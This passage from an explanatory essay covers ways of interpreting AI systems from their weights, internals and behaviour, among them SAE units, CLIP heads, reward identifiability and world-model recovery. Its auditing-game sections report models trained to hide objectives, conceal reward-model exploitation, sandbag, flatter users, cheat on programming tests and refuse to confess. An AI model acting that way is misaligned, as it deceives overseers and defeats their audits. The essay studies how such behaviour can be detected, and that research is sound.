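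The interpreter could learn this only because Atkinson knew what he had trained each network to recognise. It also did poorly after a small change. When he trained new networks to recognise two kinds of picture each, its two best guesses were both right only 1.4% of the time. In another test, he scrambled the order of some neurons, which should have ruined a network's behaviour, but the interpreter still did better than chance. It must therefore have relied partly on general statistics of the weights, not only on what the network would do.

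Conversely, very different files can describe the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the file but not the function it computes (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*). Atkinson dealt with this by including up to 400 rearranged copies of each network in the training data. The interpreter's ten best guesses then included the right answer for 86% of networks, up from 47%.

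A language model's internal states can also be interpreted using its first and last layers, which connect directly to a vocabulary. The first layer has a vector for each token, and the last turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use these layers to interpret the units of sparse autoencoders. Each unit adds a vector to the model's activations, and they calculate which tokens that vector would make more likely. For one unit in Google's Gemma 2, these included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so the unit presumably has something to do with cold.

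About a quarter of the units in two sizes of Gemma 2 favoured a coherent group of tokens, though this figure depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. They switched off some such units in Gemma and another model, Llama 3.1, while the models processed text. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the score of the expected token more than switching off a similar unit with no coherent group. Liu and Deng had therefore formed a correct idea of what the units do from the weights.

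*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, which applies a similar method to transcoders. A transcoder replaces one layer of a model and has only a few units active at a time. WeightLens identifies tokens with unusually strong connections to a unit, either directly or through units in earlier layers, then runs the model to check that those tokens activate the unit. It found descriptions that passed this check for 58.8% of the units in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 and 25.4% in Llama 3.2. It largely missed units that respond to a token only in certain contexts.

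Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders on a model's activations, so neither method relies purely on the original weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that a transcoder may imitate a layer's output without working in the same way. An accurate description of the transcoder's units could then be wrong about the model.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this problem with a method called SITH, which needs neither data nor further training. They applied it to the part of CLIP that processes images. Attention heads in this part move information from one place in the image to another. SITH breaks up the weights that determine what a head passes on:

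W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are directions in the activations that the head reads from, and the columns of V are directions it writes to. Each number in Σ is the strength of the link between a column of U and the corresponding column of V.

CLIP learned to give pictures and their captions similar vectors, so Gentile and colleagues can compare the directions in V with the vectors CLIP's text encoder produces for words and phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. Using SITH, they described one direction as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases, and another as a mixture that included "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

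One test of the descriptions used pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds. Removing the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the group of pictures it had classified least accurately. Removing the same number of directions at random made CLIP slightly less accurate. The descriptions are unlikely to have guided such a useful change if they were mostly wrong.

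### The vocabulary as an anchor

These methods propose labels without using pictures or passages of text, but they still need something that links the model's numbers to words. For Gemma, this is the list that pairs each token's number with a string of letters. Without that list, Liu and Deng's calculation would show only that a unit favours, say, tokens 4,117 and 20,953. For CLIP, it is the text encoder, which works because it was trained on millions of captions that people wrote for pictures.

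The token list and the text encoder come with the model, so they can reasonably be counted as part of its insides. Including them makes a language model much easier to interpret than a brain, which has no list of words attached. But the list connects a vector only to the letters "freezer". An investigator who knew no human language could match the vector with the letters and still not know that either had anything to do with cold.

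The vocabulary is also less helpful in a model's middle layers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these layers as using a "vector language wholly independent of the vocabulary". Golimblevskaia and colleagues likewise found few units they could describe in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Running the model on more text may not fix this, because the usual descriptions based on activations were also poor where WeightLens failed to find a description.

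## What behaviour leaves undecided

Even if an investigator knew what a system would do in every possible situation, she might be unable to tell what it believes or wants, or how it works. Behaviour may therefore not be enough for an investigator who ignores the system's weights and activations because they are so hard to interpret without outside knowledge.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist visiting people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. They say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and they agree when she points at a rabbit and asks, "Gavagai?" She translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so "gavagai" could mean either of those instead.

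She could point at the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts, since an ear isn't a foot. But that depends on her translation of the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as". If the phrase instead means "is part of the same animal as", a "yes" is also consistent with "gavagai" meaning a rabbit part. Quine thought she could always protect one translation by adjusting others in this way. He concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

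Many people will find the last step hard to accept, since the speakers presumably know what they mean. Examining their brains might show that they track rabbits as whole animals, which would favour the translation "rabbit". But someone determined to defend the other translation could describe the same process as tracking connected rabbit parts.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises this problem for Chalmers's proposal of thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of an AI agent, there may be no unique log, and the entries will depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation, or give up the view that the best interpretation determines what an agent's attitudes are. A log that mentioned rabbit parts instead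 of rabbits would probably do no harm. A log that reversed the agent's goals would be much worse, and behaviour can fail to rule that out too.

### A reward and its opposite

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function, which gives a number for how much it values each outcome or action, from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that behaviour depends on two unknowns: the reward function R and the planner p, which turns R into choices. Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

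| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher value |
| She dislikes tea and is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower value |
| She doesn't care and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values are |

Offering her other drinks won't separate the first two explanations, because someone who always does what she values least behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who always does what she values most. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

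Choosing between these explanations by simplicity tends to favour the wrong ones. A computer program that describes a rational agent needs only a small addition to reverse both the rewards and the planner, so the original and reversed descriptions are almost equally simple. The habit explanation is among the simplest of all. A realistic description of a person is much longer because it has to include her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine.

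People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and how sensibly they act. Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. It has to allow for mistakes, since an observer who assumed perfect rationality would conclude that a bad chess player wanted to lose.

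Examining a system's internal states may not settle what they mean. If a machine stores one voltage for each option and picks the option with the higher voltage, it is rational if high voltage means "good" and anti-rational if high voltage means "bad". The gate that computes either "and" or "or" has the same ambiguity.

### Different rewards, same choices

The ambiguity remains even if the investigator knows that the agent is rational. Imagine an agent that goes out each morning and returns each afternoon. It gets a reward of 5 for going to the café, 3 for going to the library, and 0 for coming home. It discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 for each step it has to wait. It always goes to the café.

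Now give each place s an arbitrary number, Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. If Φ is 10 for the library and 0 elsewhere, the rewards for the library trip become:

- Going there: 3 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 12
- Coming home: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10
- The whole trip: 12 + 0.9 × (−10) = 3

The trip is still worth 3, so the agent still prefers the café. But judging by the new rewards, the agent seems to like going to the library and dislike leaving it. Any choice of Φ leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, because each move takes away what the previous move added on arrival. Over a long series of moves, only the number for the starting place remains, and that is the same for every plan.

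Watching the agent in a different environment can help distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones. Suppose a bus starts bringing it home, so it no longer makes that journey itself. If the rewards are for journeys the agent makes itself, the original rewards predict that it will keep going to the café, while the altered ones predict that it will switch to the library, which would be worth 12 to the café's 5. Watching an agent with the same rewards but less patience would also reveal the difference. With γ = 0.5, the library trip would be worth 7 under the altered rewards.

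Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that when agents' choices include some randomness, observing their behaviour under the same reward function with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that function up to an added constant. In their setting, adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which observing two or three agents in different environments is enough.

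Inferring reward functions from behaviour is harder if the investigator doesn't know the agents' discount factors, which measure how patient they are. In the test problems of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), only the true discount factors could explain the behaviour. But in a toy problem with just two agents, every pair of discount factors tested fitted some reward function, and about 40% of these functions generalised badly to new tasks. All this work also assumes that the agents try to get more reward rather than less, which behaviour alone can't confirm, however many environments the investigator uses.

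### Two networks that behave alike

Behaviour can also leave open how a system works. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks of four units, each of which turns on or off depending on whether an odd number of its inputs are on, with occasional errors. Signals can loop back to earlier units in one network but only pass forwards along a chain in the other. If someone sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the probability of each result is exactly the same in both networks, so no number of these trials can tell them apart.

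Recording one interior unit can distinguish the two networks, because the unit is on with different probabilities in each. Each recording multiplies the odds in favour of the right network by about 1.2 on average, so the odds should reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. With recordings of all four units, reaching those odds takes about four trials.

The networks match only at that delay, so reading the output at other times as well might distinguish them. However, he and his colleagues prove that for any delay chosen in advance, every network with loops has a matching network without them. They also show that incomplete internal recordings can have the same weakness as behaviour, because networks that differ in an unrecorded unit may produce identical data.

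Researchers found similar internal differences in language models that perform the same task. They studied ten training runs of a small model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random starting point. All ten models could identify which person in a sentence was receiving something, with 91% to 99% accuracy. The researchers swapped activations between prompts to find the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer. This set had one head in two of the models, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining model, the smallest set they found had five heads.

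Different mechanisms can carry the same content. Two people can add the same numbers, one on paper and one with an abacus, and a model that uses three heads to pick out Mary presumably represents the same person as a model that uses one. But the loops matter a great deal to supporters of integrated information theory, which identifies experience with a system's causal structure. By the theory's measure, the looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none.

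### Recovering a world model from choices

The best argument for relying on behaviour is a theorem in Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. Their "world model" is a list of probabilities, giving the chance that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. The theorem has these assumptions:

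- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The environment's rules don't change, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions, and it makes the same choice whenever its history and goal are the same.
- For any goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

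The procedure gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways and records which it chooses. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an investigator wants to find out this figure. She tells the robot that it can succeed either by pressing a blue button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing a red button and then having the door open more than k times. A capable robot will press the button for the more likely outcome. When k is 6, it presses red, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, it presses blue, because the door has a 62% chance of opening seven times or fewer. The investigator can infer from this switch that the probability is around 0.7. She only has to see which button the robot presses each time, not whether the door opens.

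If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]. For an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals (n = 101) and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.1), the estimate for the door would be within about 0.07 of the true probability. Handling four times as many sub-goals would roughly halve the error. Even if an agent often fails, its behaviour must reveal an accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals at some minimum rate. Estimates for rare events can still be wrong by a large fraction of the true probability, because an imperfect agent may not have needed to learn about them.

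Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models on average. The procedure can't work for an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent's choices may show which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but they put no limits on how likely either is.

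The result is impressive because it requires no access to the agent's internal states. But the investigator must already know what the states and actions are and be able to set the agent goals in those terms, so she starts with many anchors. The theorem also applies to any agent that chooses well enough, including one that looks up its moves in a table. Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

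They point out that planning works out behaviour from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their own method completes the set by working out the world model from behaviour and goals. An investigator who has only the behaviour lacks both the goal and the world model. Davidson's interpreter has much the same difficulty with beliefs and meanings.

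### The auditing game

AI researchers have compared behavioural and internal evidence by planting secrets in models and asking auditors to find them. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal this. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

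*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the objective. The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but the result does not isolate the effect of access to the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on the training data, where an auditor could read about the invented study.

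Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents instead of people. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, could find the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found that the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known biases of reward models. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did no better than those without one. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with the search alone, and adding the natural language autoencoder did not improve their results.

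In 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a different game, in which auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to behaviour alone was not enough.

### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

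With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. A tool that got the audited model to write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and one that supplied the opening words of its replies reached 51.6%. None of these three tools reads activations.

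Internal tools were less useful overall. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. They made a large difference in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts by conversation, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. However, it succeeded 15 times with each of two behavioural tools.

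The poor results were partly the agent's fault, since a better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. For example, when a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming competitions, the agent failed to discover that the model was cheating on programming tests.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied the effect of a model's explanations of itself being unreliable. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI system saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions.

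| The model's explanations | Decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model worked best unless it answered untruthfully, in which case looking inside it worked best. The most successful internal tools estimated how much each fact affected the decision, which is close to calculating the result of an intervention. Sparse autoencoders and most other tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mainly detected which facts were in the input, not whether the model's decision depended on them.

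### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted secret may be unusually easy to find inside a model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with internal tools in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had included it in the model's original training instead of adding it at the end. A tool's success in an auditing game may so depend on how the secret was planted.

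Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had probably caused it.

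They collected many such experiments and asked an AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Opus always saw the original conversation, and in some tests it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, and neither did a night of automatic tuning by Claude Fable 5.

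The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For changes that did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. A planted secret is easier to notice because it shows up in the activations as something with no obvious place in the conversation, whereas a part of the prompt that causes the behaviour may not seem out of place.

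The test allowed tools to read activations but not to change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the tools had to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that internal methods in general are useless. The test also concerned questions that anyone with access to the model can answer by editing the prompt and trying again. Karvonen and colleagues note that internal tools are most valuable where no such check exists, for instance when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. They regard their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, though not a conclusive one.
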